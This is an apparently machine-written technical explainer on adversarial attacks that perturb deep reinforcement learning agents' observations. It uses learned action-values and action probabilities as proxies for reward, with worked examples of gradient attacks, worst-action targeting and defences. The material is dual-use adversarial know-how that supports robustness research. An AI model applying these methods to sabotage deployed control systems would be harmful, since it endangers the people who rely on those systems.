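# Learned action-values and action probabilities as proxies for reward in attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

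## What the attacker wants to lower and what it can measure

An adversarial attack on a reinforcement learning agent is a small, deliberate change to what the agent observes that leads it to act badly. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. These agents have learned to play Atari games and control robots. They share a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers, where altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice can change the network's output.

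The attacker wants the agent to collect less reward. The attacker usually cannot calculate how a given change to the observation will affect that reward, so it lowers a proxy that it can calculate. The agent's networks provide two such proxies: the learned action-value, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and the probability that the agent gives to the action it prefers.

### Return, value and advantage

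A state, s, is a complete description of the environment at one moment, while an observation is what the agent sees of it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introduction to reinforcement learning, points out that authors often write s for both. This shorthand is harmless until an attacker alters the observation without changing the state. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in a given state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of Pong.

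The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Agents mostly learn from discounted returns, but experimenters mostly report the undiscounted total reward for an episode, so an attacker who reads the agent's estimates gets forecasts of a slightly different quantity from the one in the results table.

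The state-value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its own policy π. The true action-value Qπ(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π, with no attack. The advantage, Qπ(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Suppose that "left" has an action-value of 10 and "right" one of 4, and that the policy goes left three times in four. Then V(s) is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5, the advantage of left is +1.5 and that of right is −4.5. An attacker who forces a right turn here and then leaves the agent alone lowers its expected return by 4.5.

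The agent has to learn whatever it needs of these functions. Different agents learn different things, so what an attacker can use depends on the agent.

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in an observation and outputs a learned action-value, Q̂(s,a), for each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest value. Training pushes Q̂(s,a) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Q̂ therefore estimates the value of acting optimally afterwards, which equals Qπ only if the agent has learned to act optimally. Q-learning with a table of states and actions converges to the correct values if training continues forever, but according to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), there is no general proof of this for deep networks.

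A policy-gradient agent learns the policy directly. For a game with a handful of moves, the network outputs a score for each move, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. The agent draws its move at random with those probabilities. For a robot whose joints accept any torque within a range, the network outputs an average action instead, and the agent adds random noise to it. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return. The finished network contains no explicit forecast of reward, so an attacker who inspects it finds only preferences among actions.

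An actor-critic agent trains two networks. The actor is a policy network and chooses actions exactly as a policy-gradient agent does. The critic estimates value, which makes the actor's training less noisy. It estimates only the state-value V(s) in some algorithms, such as A3C and PPO, and the action-value in others, such as DDPG, which handles continuous actions. After training, deleting the critic would not change how the agent acts. An attacker could still use the critic to forecast return, but the quality of its forecasts is unknown.

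### The attack

The victim is a trained agent with fixed weights. At each step, the attacker replaces the clean observation s with a perturbed observation s+δ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalize this setting as one in which the agent draws its action from π(a|s+δ) but the environment moves on from the true state s. Their example is a car that drives into a wall because it plans its route from a false GPS reading, while its true position is unaffected by the error.

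The attack therefore lowers reward only by changing which actions the agent chooses. In a three-state example from the same paper, an adversary that always shows the agent the wrong state reduces the total reward of an otherwise optimal policy to zero. The same adversary has no effect on the reward of a policy that acts at random, because that policy ignores what it observes.

A budget, ε, limits the size of δ. Without one the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. Most often ε caps the change to any single number in the observation, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. In their Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and some other papers instead cap the overall length of the change, ‖δ‖₂. An action is reachable if some perturbation within the budget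 can make the agent take it. In many states the worst action will not be reachable.

The attacker also has full access to the agent's networks, which is called the white-box setting. It knows their structure and weights and can compute how any output changes with any input. A black-box attacker, without this access, typically trains a stand-in for the victim, attacks the stand-in, and hopes that the perturbations also work on the victim. White-box access favors the attacker, but it suits the study of proxies because any failure is then due to the proxy rather than to missing information about the victim's networks.

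In full, the attacker's problem over an episode of n steps is

minimise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ] over all δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step.

The perturbations are not separate choices. What the attacker does at step 1 decides where the agent stands at step 2, and hence what there is to attack. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy the best attack satisfies a recursive equation, and in compact form it reads

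Ṽ(s) = min over δ of Σₐ π(a|s+δ) · Q̃(s,a).

Here Ṽ(s) is the expected return under the strongest possible attack, and Q̃(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s when the attack continues afterwards. The perturbed observation enters the equation only through the policy. Each action is valued at the true state s, because the action takes effect there. Q̃ depends on the environment's rewards, its dynamics and every later attack, so an attacker who can't evaluate the right-hand side needs a proxy.

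This attacker alters the agent's observations, whereas other attackers corrupt the rewards from which an agent learns. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021), the adversary listens to the channel between environment and learner and, whenever the learner reaches a goal, flips the sign of the reward with some fixed probability. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), the adversary sees each state, action and reward, passes on an altered reward, and tries to steer the learner towards a policy of the adversary's choosing, incurring a penalty equal to the total alteration. An attacker of this kind has access to the reward by assumption, and the damage remains in the agent's weights. The attacker on observations changes neither rewards nor weights, so when it stops, the agent chooses actions as well as it did before, though perhaps from a much worse position.

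### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method takes the least computation of the ways an attacker can use its budget to lower some function f of the observation. According to *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing agents, Goodfellow and colleagues devised the method in 2014 for image classifiers, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied it to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*.

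For an observation of two numbers, x = (0.5, 0.2), the function f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ equals 1.3. With a budget of 0.1 per number, the attacker lowers f the most by reducing x₁ to 0.4, because f rises with x₁, and raising x₂ to 0.3, because f falls with x₂. This reduces f to 0.9. The drop of 0.4 equals the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × (3 + 1). The direction of each change depends only on the sign of the weight. Each number has its own budget, so the attacker should change both by the full 0.1, even though x₂ affects f less.

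The same sum explains why tiny changes to the input can change f a lot. The Atari agents that Huang and colleagues attacked read four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If f were linear with weights averaging 0.1 in size, changing each number by 0.001 could move f by up to about 2.8.

A neural network is not linear, but close to any given observation it behaves roughly as if it were, and its gradient ∇f(s), the list of slopes with respect to each input, plays the part of the weights. One backward pass through the network yields the gradient, and the perturbation is

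δ = −ε · sign(∇f(s)).

(In papers that speak of raising a loss instead of lowering a value, the minus sign disappears.)

The sign method is weak because it assumes that the slopes at s hold all the way to the edge of the budget. Let f now be 30(x₁ − 0.45)² − x₂. At (0.5, 0.2) its slopes are again 3 and −1, so the sign method again moves to (0.4, 0.3), and f falls from −0.125 to −0.225. But x₁ has moved too far, since f is lowest at x₁ = 0.45 and is higher again at 0.4. Projected gradient descent avoids this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. With steps of 0.05 it goes first to (0.45, 0.25), where the slope in x₁ is zero, and then to (0.45, 0.30), where f = −0.30. A third step would push x₂ to 0.35, outside the budget, so the method projects it back to 0.30, the nearest permitted value. Each step takes one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps in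 their standard Atari attacks and fifty to check their most robust agents.

Both methods can fail to find the best perturbation, and neither helps the attacker choose f. They require only that the attacker can evaluate and differentiate f at the current observation before the agent's next move.

### Why reward will not do for f

The obvious choice of f is the reward itself, and there are three separate obstacles to it.

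The attacker may not observe the reward. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) describes the reward function as part of the environment and unknown even to the agent, which receives only the resulting numbers. The agent does not need those numbers after training, so a deployed system may never compute them. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats eavesdropping on rewards as an extra ability that only some attackers have and that helps them time their perturbations. This obstacle is the easiest to get around. Many games show the score on the screen. An attacker who watches a competent agent for long enough can also try to infer its goal through inverse reinforcement learning, as *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) suggests.

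An attacker that can see the reward still cannot differentiate it. A perturbation changes the observation, the network maps the observation to an action, and the environment maps the action to a new state and a reward. The attacker can compute gradients through the network but not through the environment, which is a game emulator or a physical room. With a DQN, the gradient is lost even earlier, at the choice of action. A slight change to the observation usually leaves the highest-valued action the same, so neither the action nor the reward changes until the perturbation is large enough to give another action the highest value. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in *CIVA*, an attack on agents that learn a model of their world, and use the victim's own differentiable outputs instead.

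An attacker can replace the missing links in the chain with learned models. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker uses recorded demonstrations to fit one model that predicts the next observation and another that scores how unsafe that observation is, then differentiates through both models and a copy of the policy. The result is still a proxy, and it contains the errors of three learned models. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents another approach alongside the gradient methods, which is to train an adversary with reinforcement learning. This avoids gradients through the environment but requires a reward signal and many episodes of practice.

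Even if the attacker could see the next reward and differentiate it, the reward of one step may carry little information about the return. Many tasks have what Murphy calls sparse reward, which is zero for almost every state and action. In Pong, the agent loses a point when the ball gets past its paddle, but the mistake that led to this may have happened many frames earlier, when the paddle started moving in the wrong direction. During those frames every action earns the same immediate reward, zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives the attacker no direction. Rewards that arrive at every step can still mislead the attacker, because an action that earns less now may put the agent in a better position later.

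Wang and colleagues compared two versions of their attack on a simulated walking task. The return fell by 4.84 per cent when they built the attack from the gradient of the victim's predicted one-step reward, and by 26.07 per cent when they used the critic instead. They ran only five episodes of each version on this one task, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is wide and in the direction expected from the argument.

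The agent faced much the same problem during training, when it could not differentiate the environment and had to judge actions long before their consequences were known. The networks it learned are differentiable functions of the observation that draw on many episodes of experience to predict return or express a preference among actions. An attacker with white-box access can use these networks without having to train them, and can get their outputs immediately.

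Learned action-values and action probabilities are not the return, and minimising them can fail to minimise the return in three ways. The value estimate may be wrong, so the action with the lowest Q̂ may not have the lowest Qπ. A likely action may not be a good one, so making the agent abandon it may barely lower the return or even raise it. And a single-step proxy doesn't account for later attacks, so the perturbation that looks most harmful now may lead the agent away from states where the attacker could have done far more damage.

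## The learned action-value as a proxy

The equation for the strongest possible attack weights each action by Q̃(s,a), the expected return when the attack continues afterwards. The attacker doesn't know Q̃, but it can read Q̂, the victim's own estimate of the reward that will follow each action. Putting Q̂ in place of Q̃ gives an objective that the attacker can evaluate at every step. It chooses the perturbation δ that minimises

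Q̂(s, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes on seeing s+δ.

As in that equation, the action comes from the perturbed observation and its value from the clean one. In the example of the car that steers by a false GPS reading, the attacker would use the false position to predict the steering and the true position to work out how much reward that steering will lose.

### The objective for different agents

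A DQN agent takes the action a′ = argmaxₐ Q̂(s+δ, a). The attacker runs the same network twice, on s+δ to predict this action and on s to estimate its value. Suppose the values at the clean observation are 10 for left, 9 for staying put and 4 for right, and a perturbation changes the network's outputs to 6, 5 and 7. The agent now goes right, and the objective equals 4, the clean value of going right. The 7 is an artefact of the perturbation, not an estimate of the value of going right in the true state.

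For a policy that draws its action at random, the attacker minimises the average value of the actions it might draw:

Σₐ π(a|s+δ) · Q̂(s,a).

For an actor-critic agent with continuous actions, such as DDPG, the actor outputs the action itself, and the objective is Q̂(s, π(s+δ)).

The last two expressions vary smoothly with δ, so the attacker can follow their gradients. The DQN's objective, like its reward, stays constant until the action changes, so the attacker has to try perturbations at random or follow the gradient of a smooth substitute.

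Some victims, such as PPO agents, have no Q̂, so the attacker would first have to train its own action-value network from the victim's behaviour.

### Why a lower action-value should mean a lower return

The case for this proxy has two premises. One is that the estimates are exact, Q̂ = Qπ. The other is that in every state the agent's actions under attack are worth no more, on average, than its usual ones:

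Σₐ π(a|s+δ) · Qπ(s,a) ≤ V(s).

If both hold, the agent's return under attack is no higher than V(s) from any starting state. This follows from the proof of the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Under that theorem, if a new policy's actions are at least as good as the old policy's in every state, measured by the old policy's action-values, the new policy earns at least as much return. The same proof works with the inequalities reversed, when the new policy's actions are no better than the old policy's.

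The proof takes a few lines. By definition, Qπ(s,a) is the expected value of r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. At the first step of the attack, the inequality therefore gives

V(s₀) ≥ E[r₀ + γV(s₁)],

with the action chosen under attack. It holds in s₁ as well, so V(s₁) ≥ E[r₁ + γV(s₂)], and substituting this gives

V(s₀) ≥ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂)].

Repeating the substitution to the end of the episode leaves only rewards on the right, and their sum is the attacked agent's return. If the task never ends, discounting drives the remaining term to zero. Each intermediate V is the value if the attack stops at that point, but no V remains in the last line. The result therefore holds for an attack at every step, even though Qπ is defined for an unattacked agent.

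Keeping track of the amounts as well as the direction gives the performance difference formula:

return under attack − V(s₀) = E[A(s₀,a₀) + γA(s₁,a₁) + γ²A(s₂,a₂) + …].

Here A is the advantage, and the states and actions are those of the agent under attack. The result follows from the fact that each advantage is the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). In the discounted sum of these terms, every V cancels except −V(s₀).

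The formula shows that small losses add up. Without discounting, an attacker that causes the agent a loss of 1 at each of ten steps does as much damage as one that causes a loss of 10 at a single step. But minimising each term separately does not necessarily minimise the sum.

For a DQN with exact values, the inequality holds whatever the attacker does, because the agent already takes the best action and V(s) is therefore the largest of the action-values. For a stochastic policy, the inequality can fail. The earlier agent goes left three times in four, where left is worth 10 and right 4. A perturbation that raises the probability of left to 0.9 helps the agent by increasing the expected value from 8.5 to 9.4. The attacker can avoid this by evaluating the objective before it acts and discarding any perturbation that scores above V(s), the value of doing nothing. An attacker that follows a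 gradient without this check may still raise the expected value.

Exact estimates are much harder to obtain. Assuming that a DQN has them amounts to assuming that it plays optimally, because nothing can improve on a policy that always takes the best action by its own true action-values. Real networks only approximate this. For the attacker, though, it is enough that the differences between action-values in a state are right, because adding 5 to all of them doesn't change how the actions compare.

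### Steering towards the worst action

In a state with action-values of 10, 9 and 4, making the agent switch from its best action may lower the action-value by only 1, while making it take the worst action lowers it by 6. An attacker that only counts changed actions would score the two outcomes equally.

The same holds for probabilities. If the policy gives the three actions probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the expected value is 9.55. Moving 0.4 of probability from the best action to the second-best lowers the expected value to 9.15. Moving it to the worst action instead lowers the expected value to 7.15, which is six times the loss for the same fall in the best action's probability.

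Earlier attacks on agents had borrowed their aim from image classification, where any wrong label counts as a success. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik and colleagues pointed out that although an image has no worst label, a state does have a worst action, the one with the lowest action-value. They therefore defined an adversarial attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take that action.

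Their simplest attack is a random search. It adds several small noise vectors to the clean observation, one at a time, to produce a set of candidate observations. For each candidate, it finds the action the agent would take and looks up that action's value at the clean observation. It then shows the agent the candidate whose action has the lowest value. This search minimises exactly the DQN objective by trial and error. The victims were double DQNs, which have two copies of the value network to reduce overestimation. The attack used one copy to predict the action and the other to value it.

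The gradient version first turns the action-values into probabilities with the softmax function. It then computes the direction in observation space that most increases the probability of the worst action, by minimising

J = −log π(a_w|s),

where a_w is the worst action. Next it tries several random distances along that direction and values the resulting action at the clean observation each time, as the random search does. It keeps the candidate with the lowest value.

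Pattanaik and colleagues proved that minimising J gives the optimal attack under their own definition of "optimal". Their proof is that the logarithm increases with its argument, so lowering J raises the probability of a_w. This does not show that the agent will take that action. If three actions have values of 10, 9 and 4, the softmax gives the worst one a probability of 0.002. A perturbation that changes the outputs to 7, 8 and 6 raises this probability fiftyfold, to 0.09, but the DQN takes its second-best action and loses only 1 in value.

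The experiments used two small control tasks. In Cart-pole the agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, and in Mountain Car it rocks an underpowered car up a hill. The Cart-pole network had three layers of 16 units and trained for 50,000 steps, while the Mountain Car network had two layers of 100 units and trained for 40,000. The paper plots reward on a scale where 1 is the average without an attack, and its text ranks the attacks but doesn't report returns. The gradient attack did the most damage, followed by the random search. Both did more damage than the method of Huang and colleagues, which lowers the probability of the best action. They also beat a variant that followed the gradient of J for as many steps as the other attacks had samples and used the final observation.

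That variant aimed at the worst action, like the winning attack, but still lost to random search, which used no gradient but estimated the value of every candidate before using one. Much of the advantage over Huang and colleagues may therefore have come from this check, and the ranking doesn't show how much came from the check and how much from the choice of target. The tasks also suited random search. An observation in Cart-pole has only four numbers, so a few dozen samples cover the neighbourhood reasonably well, but they would cover almost none of it in an Atari observation of 28,224 numbers.

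A simpler Q-learner, built from smooth bump-shaped functions instead of a deep network, resisted the same attacks better. Pattanaik and colleagues suggested that the outputs of deep networks change more abruptly between neighbouring observations, so a small shift in the observation is more likely to cause a bad action.

### Trying each action in turn

Aiming only at the worst action wastes the attack when no perturbation within the budget can produce that action. Suppose four actions have values of 10, 9, 5 and 4, and the attack cannot produce the fourth. Forcing the third would still lower the value of the agent's action from 10 to 5, but the gradient of J points towards the fourth.

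Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this using an attack that tries every action that is bad enough. Their paper is mainly about a defence, policy smoothing, in which the agent adds random Gaussian noise to each observation before acting on it. They proved a lower bound on such an agent's expected total reward that holds against any attacker within the budget. They needed an attack to test how undefended agents would perform.

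Their budget B covers the whole episode instead of each step:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

An attacker with a budget of 1 that uses a perturbation of length 0.6 has √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 left. Against a DQN, the attack does the following at each step:

1. Run the network on the clean observation and note the highest action-value.
2. List as targets all actions whose clean value is at least λ below it, where λ is a threshold set in advance.
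3. For each target, start from the clean observation and take steps of length 0.01 in the direction that most raises the target's softmax probability. If the perturbation exceeds the remaining budget, shrink it back to the limit. Stop as soon as the agent would take the target action, and give up after 2B/0.01 steps, with B now standing for the remaining budget.
4. Of the targets reached, pick the one with the lowest clean value and show the agent that perturbation. If the attack reached none, show the clean observation and keep the budget.

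With λ = 2 and the four actions above, the attack ignores the action worth 9 and tries those worth 5 and 4. If it can reach only the action worth 5, it uses that one and the agent loses 5. Stopping as soon as the action changes saves budget, since pushing the observation further would change neither the action nor the reward. The attack uses the softmax only in the search, and it chooses which perturbation to use by the clean action-value.

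The Pong agent acts on the last four frames and the main Cart-pole agent on the last five. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter each frame once, when it arrives, and the altered frame then stays in the agent's memory. The attacker therefore keeps both an altered and a clean history. It predicts the agent's next action from the altered frames, because the agent acts on those, and estimates that action's value from the clean frames. If it used the altered frames for both, it would be estimating the value of actions in a situation that never occurred.

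In Cart-pole and in a version of Pong that ends after the first point, the attack reduced undefended agents' average reward below the guaranteed floor for smoothed agents. The averages covered 1,000 episodes and used actual, undiscounted reward, so lowering Q̂ also lowered the quantity that experimenters measure, even though the agents had learned with a discount of 0.99. Kumar and colleagues compared defended with undefended agents, but did not test a rival objective or random noise of the same size. Their results are therefore evidence that minimising the action-value lowers reward, but another proxy might have lowered it further. They also tried several values of λ (4, 6, 8 and 10 in the main Cart-pole test) and reported the most damaging one at each budget, which makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be for an attacker that had to pick λ beforehand.

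Kumar and colleagues' Cart-pole agent with five frames was much easier to attack than their agent with one, even though one frame is enough to solve the task. Using five frames increases the observation from 4 numbers to 20, and the researchers think the larger input made the value network more complex and easier to exploit.

The same attack had little effect on smoothed agents. To adapt it, Kumar and colleagues averaged the network's action-values over 128 samples of noise and assumed the agent would take the action with the highest average. As they noted, the agent acts on a single sample of noise, in which a different action may have the highest value. A smoothed DQN is in effect a stochastic policy, so an objective that matched it would sum the action-values, weighted by how often the noise leads to each action. The attack's failure may therefore be partly due to its objective as well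 as to the strength of the defence.

### Continuous actions and the critic's signal

An agent that controls a throttle or a joint has no list of actions to go through. The attacker instead works out how the observation affects the action and how the action affects the value, then multiplies the two slopes:

slope of Q̂(s, π(x)) with respect to x = ∂Q̂/∂a · ∂π/∂x.

Here x is the observation shown to the actor, and s, the critic's observation, stays fixed.

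An easy mistake is to let the critic's observation change along with the policy's. The DDPG attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* does this by following the full gradient of Q̂(s, π(s)) with respect to s, which includes the term ∂Q̂/∂s from the critic's observation. This term measures how the estimated value would change if the agent were really in a different state, which the attacker cannot bring about.

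An attack that follows the total slope of the learned action-value can help the agent. Let Q̂(s,a) = 5s − 2a, let the actor output a = s, and let the true state be s = 1, so that the action is 1 and its value is 3. The slope through the actor is −2, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 should raise the observation to 1.1, which changes the action to 1.1 and lowers the value to 2.8. The total slope, which also includes the direct effect of s, is 5 − 2 = +3, so an attacker following it would lower the observation to 0.9. The agent would then choose 0.9, which raises the value in the true state from 3 to 3.2. Pattanaik and colleagues valued every candidate at the clean observation before using it, so their attack would discard this one, but it would find no replacement.

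*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the slope through the actor alone. Its gradient attack sets

δ = −ε · g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of Q̂(s, π(x)) with respect to x, taken at x = s.

Dividing by the length of g gives the perturbation a length of ε, which fits a budget that limits overall length. With slopes of 3 and −1 and a budget of 0.1, the sign method would change both numbers by 0.1. This method changes them by −0.095 and +0.032, in proportion to their slopes. The victim was a soft actor-critic agent, which draws its actions from a bell curve. The attack used the centre of that curve as π(x).

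A single step of this kind has a weakness because training moves the actor towards the action with the highest value according to the critic. The slope is zero at a maximum, so for a perfectly trained actor ∂Q̂/∂a = 0 and g vanishes. Suppose that Q̂ = 10 − 20(a − 1)² and the actor again outputs a = s at s = 1. Changing the observation by 0.1 in either direction lowers the value to 9.8, but the gradient at the starting point is zero and gives no direction to follow. In practice g will be small instead of exactly zero, and dividing by its length magnifies whatever slope training has left. Some slope will survive where the best action lies at a joint's limit, and in soft actor-critic, which trades some value for randomness. Starting from a slightly shifted observation and taking several steps is more dependable. The DDPG attack that follows the slope as a whole fares worse, because only the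 misleading term is left once the slope through the actor has vanished.

The DDPG attack that Kumar and colleagues used on Mountain Car takes 100 steps of length 0.01. It also holds the critic's observation fixed, and it minimises

Q̂(s, π(s+δ)) + λ‖δ‖².

The second term saves budget, much like the threshold in their DQN attack. At λ = 0.001, the largest of the three values they tried, a perturbation of length 1 is worthwhile only if it lowers the critic's value by more than 0.001. The search is slow compared with a single gradient step. An attacked episode took about 20 to 44 seconds, compared with about one second for the shortened game of Pong.

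*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* compares its critic-based attack with two simpler ones on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The first is a perturbation in a random direction, which controls for the size of the perturbation. The second is computed from the actor alone, which controls for how far the action moves, since the actor's gradient can show how to change the action but not whether the change will reduce reward. If the critic adds useful information, the critic-based attack should lower the return more than either of the others. The paper plots the effects of all three attacks, but its text doesn't state which one lowered the return most.

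The paper sets the strength of the attack through a parameter α, the share of the achievable return that the attack must leave intact. It reports that as α fell, the perturbations grew and the return dropped. Larger random perturbations would probably lower the return too, so this trend is weak evidence for using the critic. The small comparison by Wang and colleagues also favoured the critic, but over the predicted one-step reward, not over random or actor-only perturbations.

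## When the learned action-value is wrong

The argument that a lower action-value means a lower return depends on exact estimates, which no trained network has. Some errors don't affect the attacker, because they leave its choice of action unchanged. Others can make the attacker waste the attack or even help the agent.

### Ranking and level

Against a DQN, the attacker compares the estimated values of the actions it can make the agent take, and forces the one with the lowest. An error shared by every estimate doesn't change this choice, and neither do errors in the gaps between estimates, as long as the same action stays lowest. For example, if moving left, staying put and moving right are truly worth 10, 9 and 4, but the DQN estimates them at 100, 30 and 29, the attacker still forces the agent to move right, as it would if it knew the true values. Errors in the values of actions the attacker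 can't force make no difference.

This tolerance is useful because DQNs tend to overestimate action-values. The training target includes the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. The attacker could ignore an error that raised every value in a state by the same amount, but *Log-normality and Skewness of Estimated State/Action Values in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the balance between over- and underestimation can differ greatly among the actions of a single problem.

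If the agent draws its action at random, the attacker compares average values, so it can choose the wrong perturbation even when the network ranks the actions correctly. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 5 and 0. One perturbation makes the agent always take the middle action, and another makes it take the best action with probability 0.6 and the worst with probability 0.4. The true averages are 5 and 6, so the first perturbation does more damage. If the network estimates the values as 10, 9 and 0, the averages become 9 and 6, and the attacker picks the second perturbation. Adding a constant to all the estimates in a state, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, would not change the attacker's choice.

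### How far a limited error can mislead

Suppose that every estimate in a state is within e of the truth. Let w be the worst reachable action, and let p be the reachable action with the lowest estimate, which is the one the attacker picks. Then

Qπ(s,p) ≤ Q̂(s,p) + e ≤ Q̂(s,w) + e ≤ Qπ(s,w) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because p has the lowest estimate. The attacker's choice, p, is therefore at most 2e better for the agent than the worst reachable action, w. The difference reaches 2e only if the network underestimates p by e and overestimates w by e. If w is worse than every other reachable action by more than 2e, the attacker is certain to choose it.

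An error shared by all actions is harmless, so e only has to cover the errors that remain after subtracting it. If the network overestimates three actions by 50, 51 and 52, subtracting 51 leaves errors of at most 1. The bound is then 2 instead of 104.

Uneven errors can make an attack much weaker. Suppose the true values are again 10, 9 and 4, and the network estimates them as 10, 6 and 7, so no estimate is off by more than 3. The attacker makes the agent stay put because that action has the lowest estimate. This costs the agent 1, when a right turn would have cost it 6. The outcome is still within the bound, since 9 is less than 4 + 2 × 3. The network ranks the best action first, so the agent plays perfectly when nobody attacks it, and the errors in the lower ranks don't show in its score.

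An attack can also help the agent. If two actions are worth 8 and 10 but the network estimates them as 10 and 8, the agent normally takes the one worth 8. An attacker who forces the action with the lower estimate makes the agent take the one worth 10, so the agent gains 2.

The shortfalls add up over an episode. By the performance difference formula, an attack on a deterministic agent lowers its discounted return by at least the discounted sum of the largest one-step losses available in the states the agent visits, minus 2e/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 200e, so an error of 0.1 could reduce the damage by up to 20. The shortfall would be this large only if the error were as misleading as possible in every state, and it will usually be much smaller.

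### Why the worst actions may be the least well learned

The attacker needs the agent's network to identify the worst action, but training mostly supplies evidence about the best one, which is what the agent needs to identify. Suppose an agent has six actions and takes a random one every hundredth step. It then takes any particular action it otherwise avoids about once in 600 steps. At this rate, a memory of 200,000 steps, the size Zhang and colleagues used for their Atari agents, would contain about 333 examples of that action, scattered over every situation in the game. The agent took more bad actions early in training, but often in different states, and the returns that followed came from a much worse policy.

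Training also tends to correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. If the network overestimates a bad action enough to rank it first, the agent tries it, does badly and lowers the estimate. But when the network underestimates a harmless action, the agent avoids it and collects little evidence that the estimate is wrong. The remaining errors should therefore tend to make harmless actions look bad. An attacker that searches for the action with the lowest estimate is especially likely to pick one of these underestimated actions.

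The attacker can't rule out errors in the learned action-values by checking how well the network fits its training data. Training reduces the Bellman error, the gap between Q̂(s,a) and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that this error is only weakly related to the accuracy of the values, because mistakes on the two sides of the equation can cancel. For example, suppose left and right lead to separate parts of an endless task, and every estimate in the left part is 50 too high. With γ = 0.99, the Bellman error there is only 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5. If left is really worth 4 and right 10, left will appear to be worth 54, so the attacker will push the agent right, which is actually the better action.

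The same paper shows that with limited data, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. If the data never include the agent turning right in some state, they cannot rule out any estimate of the value of turning right there.

### Agents trained to resist attacks

Defensive training may make the lower ranks even less reliable. For DQNs, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss. For each state, they search the permitted perturbations for the one that gives some other action the highest value relative to the agent's preferred action. The penalty raises the preferred action's value and lowers the other action's until the preferred action leads by a small margin. It contains no term for the order of the remaining actions. Lowering the other action's value could even place it below actions that are truly worse.

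Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, compared double DQNs with and without this defence on Atari games. The experiment used no perturbations. Instead, in a chosen fraction of states, Korkmaz made the agent take the action that its own network ranked second, and measured the drop in score as

(normal score − score with forced actions) / (normal score − lowest possible score).

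A drop of 0 means the forced actions did not lower the agent's score, and 1 means the agent fell to the lowest score in the game. The results are averages over ten episodes. The ordinary agents' scores dropped less than those of the defended agents. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's drop never exceeded 0.55, even when Korkmaz forced the second-ranked action in a large fraction of states.

Korkmaz concluded that ordinary agents estimate the values of non-optimal actions more accurately, reasoning that the second-ranked action should be nearly as good as the best, so a large drop in performance suggests that the network ranked it too high. This evidence is indirect because even the true second-best action is disastrous in some states, and the two agents may visit such states at different rates. Korkmaz also tested only the second-ranked action, while an attacker cares most about the lowest-ranked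 one. A direct test would restore the same game state repeatedly, force each action once, let the agent play on, and compare the average return with the network's estimate.

If this interpretation is right, an attacker who faces a defended agent can induce fewer actions and has a less reliable ranking of them. Sometimes the attacker cannot change the agent's action at all. For one defended Pong agent, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel would alter any of the actions the agent took in their tests, so even perfect action-values would not help an attacker limited to changes of that size.

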